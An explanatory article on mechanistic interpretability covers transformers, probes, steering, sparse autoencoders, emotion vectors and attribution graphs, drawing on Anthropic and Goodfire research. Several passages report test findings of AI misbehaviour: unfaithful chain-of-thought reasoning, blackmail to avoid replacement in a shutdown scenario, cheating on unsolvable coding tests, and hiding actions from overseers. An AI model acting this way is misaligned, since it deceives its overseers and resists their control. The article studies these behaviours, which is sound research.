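# How mechanistic interpretability traces what language models compute, and the work of Anthropic and Goodfire

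## How a language model computes and what its "thought" means here

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which produce text one small piece at a time. Between the question and the answer, a model carries out billions of multiplications and additions. A training procedure adjusted these steps until the model predicted well, and nobody designed them by hand. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared explaining them to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Two of the most active organisations in the field are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Goodfire, a younger company in San Francisco. They now disagree about which parts of a network are worth studying.

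### From a prompt to the next word

A sensible next word for the prompt "Ada Frost waved, and then Ada" is "Frost". Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer predicts that word roughly as follows.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then uses a learned table to replace each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. This step is called embedding. Small models use hundreds of numbers per token, and large ones can use tens of thousands. At this point, the vector for the final "Ada" represents little more than which word it is.

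Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. The model works through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part takes in the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. So at any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and whatever the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

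Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. If xⱼ is the residual-stream vector at position j, a single head adds this to position i:

O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · V · xⱼ

The number Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The head computes these shares by matching a "query" vector from position i against a "key" vector from each position up to and including i, and scales them to add up to one. The shares determine where the head copies information from, while the learned matrices V and O separately determine what it copies and in what form it arrives.

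A model with only an embedding and an output step, and no layers between them, could learn only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". It could not use the earlier "Ada Frost" to predict "Frost" after the final "Ada". Two heads in different layers can do this together. At the position of "Frost", an early head copies in the information that the preceding word was "Ada". At the final "Ada", a later head uses that information to find "Frost" and copies it forward. Elhage and colleagues named heads of the later type induction heads. Among the small attention-only models they studied, they found induction heads only in those with at least two attention layers, as one would expect if the later head depends on the earlier one's output. A large model may well do more than this with the same prompt.

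The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its hidden units, called neurons, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their small models because they had made much less progress in understanding them. Much of the field's later work has been an effort to understand MLPs.

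After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more learned matrix, the unembedding. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot produces all its text this way, including any reasoning it writes before its answer.

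### Features, neurons and superposition

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer and position while processing a particular text. At each position, a neuron has one activation, while the residual stream has a vector of them.

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for some concept or property. A direction here is a particular mixture of the numbers in an activation, and one activation can contain several features at once, added together in different strengths. In the classic example, from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The idea that concepts take this form is a hypothesis, but a good deal of evidence supports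 it. The term "feature" is also hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and doesn't commit to any of them.

Some neurons stand for a single feature, but others, called polysemantic neurons, appear to respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated images to excite this neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it wasn't responding to some trait that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

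The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but the interference is small if most features are absent most of the time.

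Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that this can happen. In one experiment they made artificial data with 20 features, squeezed them through a matrix W into five numbers, and trained the network to recover the original 20:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

When every feature was usually present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, it stored more than five, in overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five. The result is clear because the researchers had made the features themselves and knew what was there to find. It does not establish that large language models work the same way, and the researchers call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, goes further and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field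 misread its early evidence for superposition.

### What counts as a thought

A model's "thinking" can mean three things. The first is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. The second is what its activations encode, the information someone could recover from the numbers at some layer and position even if the model never puts it into words. The third is the computation itself, the sequence of causes that leads from prompt to output.

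A model's chain of thought, the information in its activations, and the computation that produces its answer can differ. Suppose a model wrote, "The surname appeared earlier, so I will repeat it," before completing the sentence about Ada. That text would be its chain of thought. The activation at "Frost" might encode both that the preceding word was "Ada" and that frost is a kind of weather. The two heads that produce the answer use only the information about "Ada", so a researcher could correctly identify the weather information in the activation even though it played no part in the answer.

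Researchers in this field call an internal state a "thought" because of its function, such as carrying an intermediate result that later steps use. The word implies nothing about experience. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) borrow a good deal from the neuroscience of consciousness but take no position on how the functions they study relate to subjective experience. In one example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As it counted to five, its activations pointed to words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

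The chain of thought is by far the easiest of these to inspect, and it helps the model solve hard problems because every later token can draw on an intermediate result once it is in the text. But the text need not be complete or even true. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, on exam questions that came with a hint at the answer, sometimes a wrong one. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1's 39%. The rates were lower still on the harder of two question sets. However, the models could answer these questions without writing anything out, so the result may not hold for tasks where they need the written steps.

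Both models are old by now, and the problem has probably grown. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control what they write in one. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase the control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through what they write. If so, anyone who wants to know why a model gave an answer will increasingly have to look at its activations and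 computation.

### From image models to today

The field's vocabulary comes from work on image models. In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to explain the neurons of these models from their weights. Two years later, at OpenAI, he and his co-authors published *Zoom In*, which proposed that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into "circuits" that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits recur in different models. One circuit detected cars by combining features for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah and his co-authors called all three claims speculative and their evidence for the third anecdotal.

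By the end of 2021 Olah was at Anthropic, where the transformer framework extended the programme to language models. The toy models followed in 2022. In 2023 Anthropic researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to extract features from a one-layer language model. By 2025 the team was drawing attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others on a single prompt. The graphs were partly a retreat from explaining the model as a whole. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the main reason for studying single examples was to get around "interference weights", which are an obstacle to any whole-model account.

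In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) announced that they were also turning from ambitious reverse engineering to problems they could attack directly. Anthropic's team described a similar shift in December 2026. By contrast, the main practical claim of Cammarata's essay is that researchers can study a network's own neurons after all.

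Anthropic's interpretability team mostly studies the company's own models. Anthropic says the team's goal is to explain how language models behave and to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as stated reasoning that differs from what the model is doing. For years the team aimed to explain a network's mechanisms in full. Lindsey now emphasises research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why Claude misbehaved in particular incidents. Because the team works inside the company, it has access to the activations of leading models. Outsiders lack this access and cannot repeat many of its experiments on the same models, though the team has released some of its tools for open models.

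Goodfire sells interpretability as a product. Eric Ho is its chief executive, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, led a research team at Google DeepMind. In Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the founders justify their work by arguing that every leading model is a black box and that companies deploy such models widely without understanding them. They want to use knowledge of a model's insides to shape its training, and to extract scientific knowledge from models that outperform human experts. They report halving one language model's hallucinations and finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease inside a model built by the company Prima Mente. Those claims come from an announcement of a $150 million funding round, so they deserve some caution. Goodfire also works on monitoring, and its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes,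 small classifiers that take activations as input, for catching models that cheat on their tasks. OpenAI has recently held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

### Kinds of evidence

How much to trust a claim about a model's internals depends on how researchers reached it. They often start with a readout, which turns activations into something a person can examine, such as a probe's score or a list of words. A readout can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, as with the weather in "Frost". To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene by deleting a direction, strengthening it or swapping in an activation from another run, then check whether the output changes. This gives evidence about causes, though a strong enough intervention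 can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

Reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the thing it explains. Olah and colleagues set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves, and the copies behaved much like the originals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description can contain false statements and still produce a good reconstruction.

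Some tests have a known answer, such as the one with the 20 artificial features. Researchers can also deliberately train a language model to have a flaw and see whether a method finds it, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. There is no known answer when researchers observe models that are in use or about to go into use. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions of its activations suggested that it sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no correct answer to compare this with, so they checked it against independent methods.

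## Finding concepts in activations and testing them by intervention

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model registers whether a sentence is in the past tense. A cheap way to check is to train a probe. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand labelled sentences, records the activation at one layer and position each time, and fits a small classifier that predicts the label from those numbers alone. In a linear probe, the classifier is a single weighted sum:

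score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a learned direction and b is a learned constant. A positive score counts as "past tense". If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activation contains information about tense in a form that a single weighted sum can extract. Researchers tend to prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself from other information in the activation.

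Like any readout, a probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use, because its training doesn't depend on what the model does next. It can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with tense. If most of the past-tense sentences came from novels, w may be a direction for fiction. Testing the probe on text from other sources will expose some of these errors, but only those the researcher thinks to check for.

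### Changing the activation

One way to test whether the model uses the information is steering, which adds a direction v to the activation, with a number α setting the strength:

x′ = x + αv

Ablation removes a direction v from an activation x by subtracting (v · x)v, where v has length one, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Researchers can also ablate a whole neuron or attention head by setting its output to zero or to its average.

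Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher saves the activations from a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carries the information that made the answers differ. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where that information travels. The model produced the copied activation itself, but that activation may never naturally occur together with the others in the new run.

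All of these tests can mislead. With a large enough α, a small model may just repeat one phrase, and a phrase like "I was so angry" is easy to over-interpret. Any large push will also change the output, whatever its direction. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which steers models along a pleasant–unpleasant direction, therefore uses the strongest push that leaves the text coherent and repeats some experiments with random directions of the same length. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), which steers models that take both images and text, shows why such controls matter. In one of its models, random directions raised the log-probability of every emotion by roughly 0.2, whereas the emotion directions raised their own emotion and, on average, lowered its competitors.

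Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Zeroing a component may give later layers an input unlike anything in training, so the model may fail for that reason even if it doesn't depend on the missing information. Ablation may also have no effect because a backup component does the same job. A null result from ablating one attention head is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use that head.

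### Sparse autoencoders

A probe only finds what somebody thought to label. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was an attempt to get a list of a model's concepts without naming them in advance. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder decides how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, in proportion to their activity, plus a constant vector c:

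x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ, dᵢ and c and the numbers bᵢ to make the following loss small on average, over millions or billions of activations. It assumes directions of length one:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises all feature activity, which pushes most features to exactly zero on any given input. The coefficient λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

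In a toy example, the activation is x = (4, 1, 1, 1) and the dictionary has six features. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, c is zero, and b is −1 for features 1 to 4 and −1.5 for features 5 and 6.

| Feature | Direction d | d · x | Activity after adding b and applying ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
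| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 3.5 | 2 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1.5 | 0 |

The decoder computes 3 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 2 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (4, 1, 1, 1), which matches the activation exactly. Features 1 to 4 could also have rebuilt the activation, one for each number, but their total activity would have been 7 instead of 5, so the penalty favours the two-feature answer. If feature 1 stood for "bridge" and feature 5 for "French", a person could read the activation as "French bridge". Training rewards only compact reconstruction, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the features mean anything to a person or affect what the model computes.

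### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's team had first hoped to avoid the problem by training models whose neurons each had a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up on this, using the example of a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network gets A right and has to guess among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The neuron with two meanings therefore gives a lower loss, even though no directions overlap.

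So they trained SAEs without changing the model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used 8 billion of its activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently introduced the same approach at about the same time.

Bricken and colleagues' best-documented feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers ablated the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held it at its maximum after the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the model switched to Arabic script. No neuron was equivalent to the feature. Only one had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and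 only in one of them. The interventions are strong evidence because the SAE was trained without the model's output, so the feature couldn't have been selected for its effects. However, the researchers chose this feature because it was easy to check, and most concepts don't have a script of their own to check against.

It was unclear whether this would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

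The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, in several languages according to Anthropic, and it also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text. Anthropic briefly released "Golden Gate Claude", a version with this feature held at a high value, which brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Other features responded to bugs in code, flattery and deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of these features, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

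### What a dictionary leaves out

The reconstructions in the 2024 study explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was missing. Some of that may be noise, but nobody knows how much, and even a small component can determine an answer. More computing power may help, since the loss fell steadily with it, roughly as a power law, over the range that Templeton and colleagues tested. Researchers can also keep the unexplained remainder in place when they intervene on a feature, so that the error doesn't distort the result. But this doesn't help someone who only reads the list of active features and wants to know whether anything important is missing.

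Making the dictionary bigger can leave a larger share of its features unused. In the smallest Claude dictionary, about 2% of the features were "dead", meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million in use.

SAEs can also miss whole concepts. The essay *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites some results that are awkward for SAEs. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on a chat model, using the kind of text used for pretraining, and did not find the direction that makes the model refuse requests. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. Training on conversations, where refusals occur, can address the first problem. The second is harder to address. Bricken and colleagues did find a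 close match for their Arabic feature (a correlation of 0.91) in a second model that differed only in its random starting point, and took this as a sign that features are more than an artefact of one model. These two findings can both be true if the common, clear-cut features recur and many of the others don't.

Features can also split as a dictionary grows. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged theirs, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three more specialised ones. The number of features therefore depends as much on the dictionary as on the model. Still, the pieces remain interpretable and form recognisable families, so splitting can be seen as a change in magnification. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also looked for a simple measure of how good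 a dictionary is and found none that satisfied them.

The names of features can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and the name describes only the strong ones. The usual reply is that strong activations affect the output more. This is close to a mathematical fact for a one-layer model, but Bricken and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive argument for deeper models.

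### Which features matter, and over what stretch of text

Anthropic still uses dictionary features, though plain probes have matched or beaten them on several practical tasks. Two recent notes describe cases where the method has been inconvenient. The team asks readers to treat the notes like remarks at a lab meeting.

The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes features that look alike but do different things. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", several features for "green" become active, and two of them have similar top examples and promote similar words. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second doesn't change it. The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one feeds into. The second feeds into features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changes the answer to "What is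 the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To see whether this generalises, the team assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, one feature changed the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. With only the top activating examples, which researchers usually use to label features, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Its score improved to 0.446 when the team added the words each feature directly promotes, and to 0.355 when they also added the downstream features. That's a modest gain on a small test. I find the near-chance starting score less striking because the team picked these groups for being hard to tell apart.

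The team tried the same approach on features related to desperation. In the test they used, an AI assistant is given evidence that it is about to be shut down and a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally identifies the set-up as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the candidate features fed into features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for talking about it. Strengthening that one feature made the model blackmail the person, and strengthening the others had no effect.

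An ordinary SAE lists the active features for every token, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of activations, many of them about punctuation or word choice. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a way to reduce this volume. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, an assistant wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The per-token features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the top turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

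A Claude model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. Per-token features were better for picking out the right turn from ten, at 95% against 74%, because they often preserve exact phrases. Turn-averaged features would probably suit an auditor who wants the gist of a long transcript, but they don't suit someone tracing how the model arrived at a particular word, because averaging discards the order of events.

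### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most discussed steering experiments of 2026 used "emotion vectors", which are built without a dictionary. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, published in April, researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), they then fed the stories back into the model and averaged the residual-stream activations to get one vector per word. Like a probe, an emotion vector starts from a label that a person chose.

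The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user said they had taken some Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers varied only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors tracked the emotion relevant at that point in the text, including the emotions of fictional characters, rather than a lasting mood of Claude's.

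The researchers then gave the model pairs drawn from 64 possible tasks, some appealing and some repugnant, and found that it tended to prefer tasks that activated pleasant emotions. Steering with a pleasant emotion while the model read an option made it favour that option more.

They also used a blackmail scenario much like the one above, in which the model plays an email assistant who is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give the highest and lowest rates as 72% and 0%, though they describe steering with both vectors at once, in opposite directions, while Anthropic's summary treats them separately. These effects are large,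 but they are weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in use, because the released model rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

Stronger steering with an emotion did not always increase the behaviour. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Steering with "calm" can also cause problems. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, activating "happy", "loving" and "calm" led the model to agree with false statements.

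Further experiments used programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, spiked as the model considered cheating and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. Steering toward "desperate" or away from "calm" increased cheating. Steering away from "calm" also produced emotional outbursts in the text, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." With steering toward "desperate", the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical while the model cheated just as much, so someone who monitored only the written reasoning might have noticed nothing emotional in it.

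*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* notes that Anthropic released no code for the study and sets out to rebuild the method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Other researchers have found emotion directions in open models too, so the evidence that such vectors exist is fairly strong, but the blackmail figures still come from one company's model.

There is more disagreement about what the vectors represent. Anthropic calls them "functional emotions" and makes no claim about feelings. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even that term goes too far. They argue that fear narrows people's attention and speeds up their decisions, whereas Claude has only learned to represent the concept of fear, and that representation shifts its output as any other context would. Researchers could test part of their argument by checking whether adding the "afraid" vector narrows what later layers attend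 to, since the attention shares in a transformer depend on the residual stream.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises an objection that is more pressing for safety work. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation may capture something like "an agent that is running out of options". Steering with the vector would still work, because it overlaps with the representation that drives the behaviour, but it would only be a proxy for that representation. The past-tense probe that had learned to recognise fiction had the same problem, and intervention doesn't solve it.

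Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The report found that vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely and vectors for unpleasant ones made them less likely, although desperation, an unpleasant emotion, rose before cheating. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris also cites a case in which "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. That example seems weaker, because a person who hadn't noticed the mistake would also be satisfied.

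Peiris proposes deciding between the two interpretations by measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done. For those episodes, Anthropic reported SAE features for concealment and avoiding suspicion but no emotion readings. If the emotion vectors are flat while the SAE features are strongly active, a monitor for desperation would miss the behaviour.

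## Tracing a computation from prompt to answer with attribution graphs

Steering can show that a feature affects a model's answer, but not what activated the feature or which later steps carried its effect to the output. Circuit tracing tries to identify both, one prompt at a time. It produces an attribution graph for a single output token, with a number for the strength of each influence between features. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the procedure, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

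### Replacing the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one place in the model. An MLP sits between the features at one layer and those at the next, and because its neurons are nonlinear, the effect of one feature depends on which others are active. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features in between.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer l:

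aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D(1→l) a₁ + D(2→l) a₂ + … + D(l→l) aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream, aₗ lists how active each feature is, and ŷₗ is the prediction of the MLP's output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on feature activity like the one for sparse autoencoders. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%.

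Letting each transcoder feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often strengthen the same information layer after layer. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer.

Replacing the output of every MLP with the transcoder's prediction gives a "replacement model". Ameisen and colleagues found that, for a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, rightly cites this figure as a limitation, but the test excluded easy tokens. The researchers used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside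 Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on its own set of prompts. Comparing such figures across studies is nearly pointless because they depend so much on the prompts and the model.

### From the replacement model to a graph

The model built from transcoders is wrong half the time, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they want to study. They run the original model on that prompt and record its activations. At every layer and position, they then add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention shares, and the factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer, at their recorded values. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but this isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the outputs would match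 however badly the transcoder had learned.

The freezing has a useful consequence. The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds of the features themselves, so the direct influence of feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

influence of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

The weight wₛₜ adds up every route by which the vectors that s writes can reach t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 5 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3. If "say a capital" contributes 2 and everything else contributes −1, "say Austin" receives a total input of 4 before its threshold is applied. The influences on a feature always add up to its full input. Some of these influences come from error terms, which appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because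 nobody knows what produced them.

Even a short prompt can give millions of arrows. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each influence and scale the inputs of every node to add up to one. If A is the resulting matrix, summing over paths of every length gives

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of B measures how much one node influences another by all routes together. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output reduces their number roughly tenfold. Hundreds often remain, with tens of thousands of arrows between them.

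People then label each feature by hand, based on the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, and group features that play the same role. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but they go into one group because only the word's first letter matters here. This is the most subjective step. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before running the experiments that tested them, so at least the results couldn't influence the labels.

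In those experiments, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Setting the features to zero often has too little effect, probably because the transcoder captures only part of the mechanism, so they usually set them to a negative multiple of their normal value. The way they apply the change nearly guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next will match the graph, so that match is weak evidence that the graph is right. Effects further along are more informative, especially those on the model's output.

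### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" together go with "Austin".

In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promote a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features both promote "say Austin", which promotes the answer. Other arrows run directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut at the same time.

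When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals. Both results fit the graph, but suppression can disrupt an answer for many reasons.

A substitution experiment gave better evidence that the model uses the intermediate step of identifying the state. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Other substitutions also worked, although the features for some places that aren't US states had to be activated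 more strongly. The experiment establishes that the model uses the intermediate step, but doesn't measure how much of the original answer came from that step and how much from the shortcut.

### 36 + 59

Addition is a useful test case because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all of them and plotted which sums activated each feature. The plots showed that some of their labels were wrong. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text examples, but it responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

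For "calc: 36+59=", Haiku uses parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into "the sum is near 92". Another path computes the last digit. Features for a final 6 and a final 9 feed into a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which promotes "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths produce the right answer, 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

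The 6-and-9 feature acts like an entry in a memorised table, and there is a mathematical reason for such a step. Suppose a feature receives p(a) from the first number and q(b) from the second, and becomes active when the total is above zero. Could it detect every pair that adds up to 5? It would have to be active for 1+4 and for 2+3. But

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

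If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4. A single step therefore can't turn two digits into their sum. The model first needs features for particular combinations of digits, which later features can group by their sum.

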